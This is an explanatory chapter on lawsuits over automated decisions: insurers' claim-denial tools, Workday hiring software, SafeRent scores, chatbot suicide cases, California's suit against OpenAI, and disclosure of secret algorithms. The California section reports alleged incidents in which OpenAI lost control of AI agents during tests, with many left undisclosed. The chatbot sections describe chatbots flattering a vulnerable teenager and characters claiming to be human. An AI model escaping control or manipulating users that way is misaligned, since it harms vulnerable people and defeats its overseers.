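The case is far from a verdict. In March 2026 the court issued a broad order requiring UnitedHealth to hand over documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the claimants until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and told both sides to be ready for trial by December 2027. Those dates may have been postponed, since the magistrate judge told both sides in September to propose new ones. Humana, which used the same tool, faces a similar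 class action, according to Potter.

### Cigna's PxDx

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in batches without opening patients' files. They used a system called PxDx, which flags treatments that do not match a list of approved diagnoses. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

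Patients sued in California that July. Cigna had refused a claim from one of them, Randall Rentsch, in February 2018, but he learned of PxDx only from ProPublica's article five years later. His health plan gave him three years to sue, so Cigna argued that he was too late.

Cigna attacked ProPublica's story as well as the lawsuit. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, it called the story "misleading and inflammatory" and said that PxDx identified, at low cost, claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx seems to apply fixed rules without machine learning, but software that applies fixed rules can still be an automated decision system. Lawyers can avoid arguing over the term by describing what the software does.

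In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled that three of the six claimants could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had not used it on them. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter and that none existed for the three. These claimants alleged that Cigna often hid its use of the system but offered no evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A newspaper story about 300,000 refusals does not show that the system refused a particular client's claim. Lawyers need a document showing this for each claimant, and before suing they may be able to get one through an access request or a demand for the claim file.

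Drozd also dismissed all six claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. The other three claimants, including Rentsch, could continue with two claims. One alleges breach of fiduciary duty, which requires those who run employer health plans to act in members' interests, and the other alleges unfair competition under California law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that both survived because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. Like the case against UnitedHealth, this one therefore depends on a written promise.

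By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named claimants in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), in which both sides asked for more time. An earlier *Minute Order* (2026) had set deadlines of 15 October 2026 for the request for class status and 23 December for Cigna's reply. More than three years after ProPublica's story, no court has decided whether PxDx was lawful.

### When a software vendor answers for a refusal

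Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that he alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

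American employment discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software company can be an agent if employers delegate part of their traditional hiring role to it, such as rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer typed in would not qualify, because the employer still makes the selection. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some people and rejected others, as a recruiter does. Lin reasoned that if the law distinguished between human and software decision-makers, employers could escape it by buying software.

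Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because the company did not find workers for employers, and she dismissed his claim that it discriminated on purpose. She also assumed that his account of the software was true, so Workday can still win by proving that its customers made the decisions.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Under the age discrimination law, people must opt in to a collective action, whereas an ordinary class action for damages includes everyone affected unless they opt out. More than 15,000 people have joined this one, though Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock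 Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

Workday asked Lin in November 2026 to break up the age collective and to refuse class status for the race, sex, age and disability claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue one by one, which few could afford. She will hear the motion on 9 March 2027, according to Mills.

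Workday's point about its customers has statistical force. Suppose that one employer advances 30% of applicants and another 10%, and that neither treats older people differently:

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the first employer | 200, of whom 60 advance | 800, of whom 240 advance |
| Applied to the second employer | 800, of whom 80 advance | 200, of whom 20 advance |
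| Total who advance | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

Older applicants advance at 54% of the rate of younger ones, and American regulators have long treated anything under 80% as a warning sign. But here the whole gap comes from where people applied. The claimants can account for this by comparing older and younger applicants for the same job, then combining the results across jobs. If the gap remains wherever a feature was on and nowhere else, it will be hard to blame the customers for it.

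### The SafeRent settlement

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. She had 17 years of good rental history and a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. The management company refused her because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, and told her it could not override the result. She and others sued SafeRent in 2022, alleging that its scores relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

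SafeRent argued that landlords, not SafeRent, decided whom to accept. In July 2023 a federal judge nevertheless let the main housing discrimination claims proceed. The parties then settled, and the court approved the terms in November 2024:

- SafeRent paid about $2.3 million, roughly half of it for tenants and the rest for lawyers' fees and costs.
- For five years it would not give landlords across the country a score or a recommendation to accept or decline when it knew that an applicant had a voucher.
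- It could introduce a new score for such applicants only if an independent body that the claimants accepted had validated it.

SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. Its change in practice mattered more than the money, because it applied to voucher holders in every state, while the payments went only to people in Massachusetts. The change also addressed the alleged fault without stopping landlords from checking applicants' records themselves. But it did not help applicants who had poor credit and no voucher.

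### Is a chatbot a product?

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. He had spent months in intense conversation with one of the app's characters. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology.

Garcia's lawyers treated the app as a badly designed product, like a car with faulty brakes. A claimant making this argument identifies a design choice, such as the lack of a real age check or a character that insists it is human. They then show that a safer design was available and that the choice helped cause the injury. Under strict product liability, they do not have to prove that the maker was careless. They can also focus on how the company built the app instead of on any one sentence the chatbot wrote.

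Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, as it protects films and video games, and that its users have a right to receive them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She accepted that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also kept Google in the case.

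Conway's distinction works well for age checks and parental controls, which have nothing to do with what a character says. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager, because that part of the design appears only in the chatbot's words. A higher court might have resolved the question, but in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. By then Character Technologies had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Under federal evidence rules, plaintiffs cannot use such a later change to prove that the old design was defective, though they can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

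Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They alleged defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They cited OpenAI's own monitoring, which they said had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet no one had ended the conversations or alerted his family. They later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm before he died.

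OpenAI mostly disputed that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use and bypassed its safeguards. It also invoked Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, although ChatGPT writes its own answers. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide. The Raines' best reply is the 377 flags, because a company whose software had detected the danger will struggle to argue that the death was unforeseeable. But the flags do not prove that a different response would have saved him, and experts will disagree about that. It is unclear whether a jury has heard the case.

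Foreseeability is a bigger problem when a user harms someone else. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A claimant in that suit has to show what the gunman told ChatGPT and why it should have alarmed the company.

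New cases keep coming. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which also worked on the Garcia and Raine cases, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

In the insurance cases, STAT and ProPublica found the systems and lawyers followed, but the chatbot families found the conversations on their children's phones and computers, and reporters learned many of the details from the court papers. *The New York Times* covered both chatbot cases as the families filed them. The coverage made it harder for the companies to wait for a judgment, and OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raines' suit. Reuters' report on Meta's chatbot rules, published less than two weeks before that suit, had already drawn attention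 to the subject.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He accuses the company of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about their safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its published technical reports and to stronger safeguards.

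A private claimant would have had trouble bringing this case. California's unfair competition law lets private claimants sue only if they have lost money or property, and the break-in cost ordinary ChatGPT users nothing. The attorney general needs no injured client and has several other advantages:

| | Private claimant | State of California |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before suing | Public records, leaks and the claimant's own files | Investigative subpoenas, like the one Bonta served on OpenAI in September |
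| Arbitration clause | May have to obey it | Not bound by terms that customers signed |
| Penalties under the unfair competition law | None | Up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant |
| Profits from the unlawful conduct | Generally only money the claimant lost | Bonta is asking for them |
| Public nuisance | Must have suffered a special injury | Can sue for the public as a whole |
| Damages for a death or injury | Yes | No |

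The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta has sued two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a judge counted 80 incidents against each, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. If the judge counted a million misleading messages to customers against each, it would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeal court approved a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson, based on $1,250 for each deceptive communication about surgical mesh. Bonta's allegation of deception may therefore lead to a far larger penalty than his allegation of poor monitoring.

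The bolder claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right the whole community shares, traditionally by blocking a road or polluting a river. California local governments used it against makers of lead paint and won a $305 million settlement, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in a case about opioid painkillers. Bonta has to persuade a judge that the way a company tests software can be a nuisance even when the one known attack did limited damage. If he succeeds, the court could order OpenAI to remove the danger. The court might then have to supervise how the company trains and tests models, which few judges are equipped to do.

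State attorneys general also choose their cases for their own reasons. They are elected politicians who can drop or settle a suit without consulting the people the company harmed. Even so, government lawyers can get changes that individual claimants cannot, as the US Justice Department did over Facebook's housing adverts. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News.

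### Whether to settle

None of the private cases described here has produced a final judgment on whether the software was lawful. SafeRent and Character Technologies settled, and in the cases against the insurers and Workday, the parties are still disputing who may sue together. Claimants therefore have to weigh a settlement offer against several more years of litigation. Lokken's estate has been in court for three years and will wait at least another year for a trial, and appeals are likely after that.

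A settlement can also include a remedy that a court might not order. SafeRent agreed to change its practice nationwide and to let the claimants approve the body that validates any new score. If Louis had won in court, the judge might have ordered little beyond damages for tenants in Massachusetts.

Settling mostly harms people outside the case. Because Garcia settled, no appeal court ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech, so the next family has to argue the question again. Their lawyers can still quote Conway's decision, but other judges are free to ignore it. Claimants who can afford to wait should wait to settle at least until the judge has ruled on the main legal question, as Garcia and Louis did.

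A settlement can also keep evidence from the public, because documents that a company handed over in confidence may never be shown at a trial. The next claimant may then spend years obtaining them again. Class settlements are more open because a judge has to approve the terms after a public hearing, which is why the terms of SafeRent's settlement are known and those of Character Technologies' are not.

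Lawyers can negotiate over secrecy as well as money in a settlement. A family may reasonably want the amount kept private, but it can refuse to promise silence about the product and ask to keep the right to share documents with regulators and other claimants. Some states also limit secrecy by law. Florida makes agreements that conceal a "public hazard" unenforceable and lets news organisations challenge them. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as such a hazard, but a newspaper could ask a court to decide.

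## Proving the case: disclosure, trade secrets and expert witnesses

The patients suing UnitedHealth have to prove what part its software played in ending their care, but UnitedHealth holds the code, the logs and every other patient's file. Most people who challenge an automated decision system have this problem. Their lawyers can ask the court to order the defendant to hand over the evidence, or look for a rule under which the defendant may lose if it withholds it.

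### Getting the evidence

Disclosure, which Americans call discovery, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. In the United States, a party can demand almost anything relevant, as long as the cost is proportionate to what is at stake. Many continental European courts expect a claimant to identify the particular documents they want.

A request for "the algorithm" is vague and easy to refuse. Claimants should instead ask for the version in use on the day of the decision, its variables and weights, the claimant's log entry, and the number of people accepted and refused in each group. To prevent "fishing expeditions", the EU Court of Justice has let national courts reject vague requests in competition cases, according to Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases*. Judges may well treat requests about software the same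 way. Before suing, lawyers should also ask the defendant to preserve its logs, because many systems overwrite old ones.

A protective order limits who may see disclosed material and what they may do with it. Typically, the company puts its source code on a computer with no internet connection, where the claimant's expert can read it and print a few pages. The claimant is often not allowed to see the material. This can hide mistakes. For example, an expert who reads that a patient lives with her daughter cannot know that the daughter has moved out. Lawyers should therefore ask for the claimant's own record to be exempt from the order's strictest terms.

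A judge can also appoint a neutral expert. American federal judges seldom do this, while English judges can order the two sides to share one. A neutral expert is most useful when a question has one right answer, such as whether a program applies the published rules. An expert would have settled little in the dispute over COMPAS, because both sides' figures were correct.

### Shifting the burden of proof

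Under EU equality law, if a claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none. The EU Court of Justice applied this idea in 1989 to the pay system of Danfoss, a Danish company. Staff could not tell how the company had calculated their pay supplements, and women earned less on average. The court held that the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. By the same reasoning, reliable figures from an outside test might be enough to make an employer explain a secret hiring score.

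The revised Product Liability Directive of the European Union (2024) contains more detailed rules. A claimant first presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court can then order the company to disclose what it has, in a form people can understand if that is proportionate. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
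- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the harm is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. When the technology is complicated, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that someone injured by an AI system should not have to describe precisely how it works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

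The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data files. These rules would therefore help a family who blamed a chatbot for a teenager's psychiatric illness, but not someone denied a job or a benefit by software.

Less than four months before the December deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more countries had drafts, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. It is unclear how many have finished since. A directive does not bind companies directly, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for its national law.

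### Idaho's care budgets

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disclosure worked much as claimants hope. Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. In 2011 the state cut many of their budgets, by as much as 42% according to a complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019). The ACLU of Idaho says officials called the reasons "trade secrets". The claimants' lawyer told Courthouse News that officials had refused to show anyone the formula before the lawsuit.

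An assessor ticked boxes on a six-page form, and software applied a simple formula that started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the faults in how the state had worked out those amounts. The health department began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nobody, or impossible figures such as a budget of $24 million. The department built the formula from the remaining 733 records. The judge put the loss at 66% of the original sample, apparently because he left out the 1,300 records discarded first. Since 733 is 21%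 of 3,512, the loss was 79%.

The department argued that 733 records were enough to be statistically significant. But a large sample does not help if the missing records differ from the rest, and one region was badly under-represented. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little. When staff reconsidered budgets by hand in the past, they raised 62% of them. People with low budgets were presumably more likely to ask for a review, so this does not mean 62% of all budgets were wrong.

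The federal district court in Idaho ruled in March 2016 that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it. The judge told the parties to agree on a plan, which spared them an expensive hearing.

The case had taken four years to reach this point, and the judge ordered the state to pay $400,234 in legal fees. The state objected to paying for the investigation of the formula, among other things, but the judge held that the claimants could not have won without understanding it.

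### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers using scores that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results. The district wanted to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. A teacher with a score of −2.01 fell into the lowest category, while one with −1.99 did not.

SAS kept its code secret from the district and the teachers, and the district never checked the scores, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. Correcting one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

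The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. He held that the teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. But he did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that when an agency's use of secret algorithms violates due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

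The judge let the claim about checking scores go to trial and dismissed the teachers' other claims, but the parties settled before a final judgment. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### A secret score at sentencing

A Wisconsin judge who had seen Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores sentenced him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because Northpointe, which made COMPAS, kept their weights secret. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

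The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report containing a score must carry five written cautions. One is that Northpointe keeps the weights secret, and another is that some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. These cautions are of limited use because a judge who reads that a score may be too high still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

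Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about it.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. British public bodies must consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. According to Maxwell and Tomlinson's *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (2020), the question was whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm for bias.

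The lower court had rejected Bridges's claim partly because nobody had shown that the police's facial recognition software was biased. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) calls that putting "the cart before the horse", since the public sector equality duty exists to make authorities find out whether there is bias.

The police relied on an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He found that 98.5% of the false alerts involved white people, almost the same share as among the correct ones, and concluded that he had seen no racial bias. But he did not know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert. By his figures, about 205 false alerts were for white people and three for others. If 100,000 white people and 500 others had passed, the others would have been almost three times as likely to cause a false alert. Three alerts are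 too few to prove bias or to rule it out.

The software's supplier said its training data was balanced but would not release the details, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier and that having officers review each match did not fulfil that duty. Bridges won a declaration that the police had broken the law, on this and other grounds, without proving that the software discriminated against anyone.

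### Why the results differ

| Case | What was secret | How the court dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | A formula the state had built itself | Ordered disclosure, then found the formula unreliable |
| Houston | A company's scoring software | Left it secret but let the teachers' challenge proceed |
| *Loomis* | A company's weights | Left them secret and required written cautions |
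| *Bridges* | A company's training data | Left it secret and held that the police had broken their duty |

A court ordered disclosure of the system's rules only in Idaho, where the state owned them. In the other cases, the outcome depended mostly on which side would lose if the facts stayed unknown. Houston's teachers had to show that nobody could check their scores, and Bridges had to show that the police had not tried to check the software for bias. They did not have to prove that a score was wrong or the software biased, and the suppliers' secrecy helped their case. Loomis had to show that secrecy had made his sentence unfair, so gaps in the evidence counted against him.

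The *Loomis* and Houston rulings are still hard to reconcile. The Houston teachers also received some of the information behind their scores, including a list of their pupils, but the judge found it inadequate. The best explanation is that the scores carried different weight. Houston had made low scores a reason for dismissal, whereas Loomis's judge had given COMPAS little or no weight. Claimants should therefore collect evidence of how a score works and how officials use it, such as targets and staff instructions.

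### How a published investigation enters a case

A published investigation often first serves a legal case as a lead. A reader, like Randall Rentsch in the Cigna case, can call a lawyer without proving that the story is true. Lawyers can also use published findings to support a complaint, as they did against UnitedHealth, because American judges generally accept specific factual allegations as true at that stage. The lawyers still need reasonable grounds for their allegations, so they should read the documents behind a story as well as the story itself.

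Published findings are hard to use as evidence at an American trial. A newspaper article is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Judges normally exclude hearsay because the opposing side cannot cross-examine whoever made the statement. The reporter could testify, but the defendant would then ask about unpublished notes and confidential sources.

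A statistical finding also needs an expert witness to present it. Before a jury hears the testimony, the judge must be satisfied that the witness is qualified, has enough data and has applied a reliable method properly. An expert therefore usually has to repeat a newsroom's study, and may get a different result. The original may cover a different place or period from the case, or contain a mistake, as ProPublica's COMPAS data did.

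English civil courts admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it, and many continental judges can weigh whatever the parties submit. But a study carries less weight in any court if nobody can answer questions about it.

ProPublica published its COMPAS analysis only about seven weeks before the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling, and no expert defended it before the judges. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the court cited the investigation. But the court also noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis, and wrote that it was in no position to judge the reliability of any of the studies. The reporting contributed to the court's caution about minority offenders, though the court did not find that COMPAS was biased. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at a trial, but the court did not decide this because the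 rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

Reporters can make their findings easier to use in court by keeping the raw records, the exact version of their code and a note of everything they excluded. If they can publish enough for an expert to repeat the study, lawyers may not need to call the reporters as witnesses.

### The academic as a witness

In England, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side paying them. American experts work more openly for one side, and in federal court they must normally disclose their fee, their publications from the past ten years and their recent testimony. No expert should agree to a fee that depends on winning. An academic who has campaigned against a system can still testify, but the other side will use the campaign to suggest bias.

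Cross-examination tests the limits of an expert's claims. In Houston, the economist Jesse Rothstein testified that nobody could check a score without SAS's secret information, and the district offered no evidence to rebut him. But under questioning before the trial, he also agreed that good evidence linked scores to effectiveness, if effectiveness meant raising pupils' test results. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas cited this answer when it rejected the claim that using the scores was irrational. His two answers were consistent, because a score can be useful on average and still be wrong for one teacher.

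Another academic in the case, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, said it was "debatable" whether districts should use such models at all, and the two sides then argued about what she meant. Before they testify, experts should decide exactly which claims their evidence supports.

Expert witnesses can strengthen their evidence by admitting what they do not know. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, acknowledged that he could not say whether the police software discriminated, because he had not seen its training data. His more important point was that the police could not know either.

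Academics who get access to a system as expert witnesses may lose the freedom to publish what they find. A protective order usually limits the use of disclosed material to the lawsuit and requires everyone to return or destroy it afterwards. An expert who finds an important flaw in the code may be barred from describing it in a journal or even warning another city that uses the same product. Before signing, academics should ask for the right to publish their methods and anything that becomes public in court. A university team can also have one member read the code while another, who never sees it, continues testing the system from the outside, so that both can write about those tests.

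### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Companies have a real interest in secrecy, because competitors could copy a model that took years to build. Houston's lawyers argued that the teachers' rights did not entitle them to "put SAS out of business". Disclosure can also make a system easier to game or attack, as the Spanish government argued about BOSCO, its electricity-discount software.

The Idaho case also produced a good compromise. Assessors used a booklet of questions whose scores affected participants' budgets. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it, and hearing officers would not let them use it in an appeal. The publisher warned that disclosure could reduce sales and let people prepare their answers. The US District Court for the District of Idaho found that participants could not prove a scoring mistake without the booklet. The judge suggested giving them only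 the scoring pages and worksheets they needed, under a protective order.

Orders like this can be fair to the claimant and still prevent the public from learning what the experts found. If the court seals the experts' reports, the next claimant has to start again, as after a confidential settlement. SAS also produced the scores Tennessee used for its teachers, so a fault in any shared code could have affected people in both states. Reporters can't check sealed evidence, and voters can't tell whether officials bought a good product.

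Since American court filings are normally public, lawyers can put the most important figures in a motion the judge has to decide and black out only what is sensitive. Anyone can read how Idaho reduced 3,512 records to 733 because the judge included the figures in his ruling.

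## What changes after an exposé or a judgment

Civio still did not have BOSCO's code more than three months after winning the right to see it. Published findings often lead to little change too. A company may apologise and carry on, or change only the feature that reporters tested. Somebody has to test the system again, sometimes years later, to find out whether it has improved.

### Six kinds of result

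The table runs from the weakest result to the strongest, judged by how hard each is to reverse.

| Result | Example | How to check that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Facebook said in February 2017 that it had built a system to catch discriminatory adverts | Repeat the original test exactly |
| Pause | Facebook suspended advertisers' option to exclude racial groups in November 2017 | Find out who can end the pause, and ask again on a fixed date |
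| Technical fix | Facebook removed age, gender and postcode from an advertising tool in 2019 | Compare results before and after, including for groups the fix does not mention |
| Withdrawal | Rotterdam stopped using SyRI in 2019 | Ask how staff choose people now, and look for a successor in contracts and budgets |
| Compensation | Australia refunded Robodebt payments | Count the people paid, and separate new money from cancelled debts |
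| New law | California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 | Read the exceptions and count the times anyone has enforced it |

The order is only a rough guide. New York City's law on hiring tools has had less effect than many voluntary withdrawals, because the city barely enforces it. A company can also pay compensation and keep the system that caused the harm. Deese (2026) reports in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* that Meta reached a settlement in August 2026 with 29 states that accused it of addicting and harming children. Meta promised to make major changes to Facebook and Instagram and to pay at most $17.1 billion. A reporter should ask what could lower that payment, and the promised changes need to be tested separately.

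### Facebook's housing adverts

The longest well-documented example began in October 2016, when ProPublica bought an advert in Facebook's housing category. It aimed the advert at people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "affinity", which Facebook assigned based on the pages and posts people liked. Facebook approved the advert in 15 minutes, although US law bans housing adverts that show a racial preference. ProPublica later clarified that the advert was not for a home, so the test showed that Facebook let advertisers exclude these groups, but not that it would approve an unlawful housing advert.

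In November 2017, nine months after Facebook announced its new detection system, ProPublica ran a second test, advertising a fictional flat with the same exclusions as in its first test. It also bought dozens of other rental adverts that excluded groups such as Jews, mothers of high school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every advert, all but one within three minutes. The only changes the reporters could find were that "Ethnic Affinity" was now called "Multicultural Affinity" and appeared in a different menu. Facebook blamed a technical failure and said the system had caught millions of other adverts, which may be true. The federal housing department had already closed its inquiry, so without the second test Facebook's announcement would probably have ended the matter. Later that month Facebook suspended the option to exclude racial groups.

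By then people were also suing. Civil rights groups, a union, job seekers and Facebook users brought five legal actions between November 2016 and September 2018, and Facebook settled all of them in March 2019. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) lists the main terms:

- Anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit had to use a separate portal, without targeting by age, gender, ethnic affinity or postcode.
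- These adverts had to cover an area with a radius of at least 15 miles.
- Facebook's "Lookalike Audience" tool, which finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, could no longer consider traits such as age, gender and postcode for these adverts.
- The claimants could test the platform to see whether the changes worked.

Facebook denied wrongdoing. It paid the fair housing groups $1.95 million and gave them $500,000 in advertising credit, according to Inman (2019). Facebook was then earning about $1.95 million every half hour from advertising in the United States and Canada. The settlement's value to the public therefore depended on whether the new portal worked.

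### Why the new portal was not enough

The portal limited targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see an advert. Facebook then chooses which of those people see it, a step called delivery. In April 2019, a month after the settlement and before the portal opened, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) showed that delivery could produce unequal audiences by itself.

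"Discrimination through Optimization" (2019) tested hundreds of Facebook adverts, which cost more than $8,500 to run. With identical targeting, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The same advert reached an audience that was more than 55% male on a very small budget and less than 45% male on a larger one, because other advertisers were bidding more to reach women.

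Ali and colleagues also tested when the skew began. They made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the adverts to different audiences. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images itself. The researchers tested only their own adverts, so they could not say how skewed job and housing adverts were in general.

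In December 2019, *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) reported another test of the tool that Facebook had changed under the settlement. The researchers gave both the old and the new version a list made up entirely of women and asked for similar people. The advert reached an audience that was 96.1% women with the old version and 91.2% women with the new one, which did not use gender. The researchers said they did not think Facebook had broken the settlement. It had removed the variables it promised to remove, but the remaining ones acted as proxies for them.

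### The federal settlement and the redesign

The housing department charged Facebook with discrimination days after the 2019 settlement. The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued and settled on the same day in June 2022. Meta, as the company was now called, again denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it also had to stop using the modified Lookalike tool for housing adverts and correct how it delivered those adverts.

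Meta built a Variance Reduction System for this. The system compares the people who could see an advert with the people who do, counting impressions, which are the times an advert appears on a screen. It calculates:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of actual impressions|

Suppose women account for 50% of the eligible impressions and 60% of the actual ones. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%, because moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would make the shares match. When the variance is too high, Meta raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular viewers. Meta asks users their gender, but it has to estimate race from surnames and postcodes. The variance by race must be no more than 10% for 81% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions.

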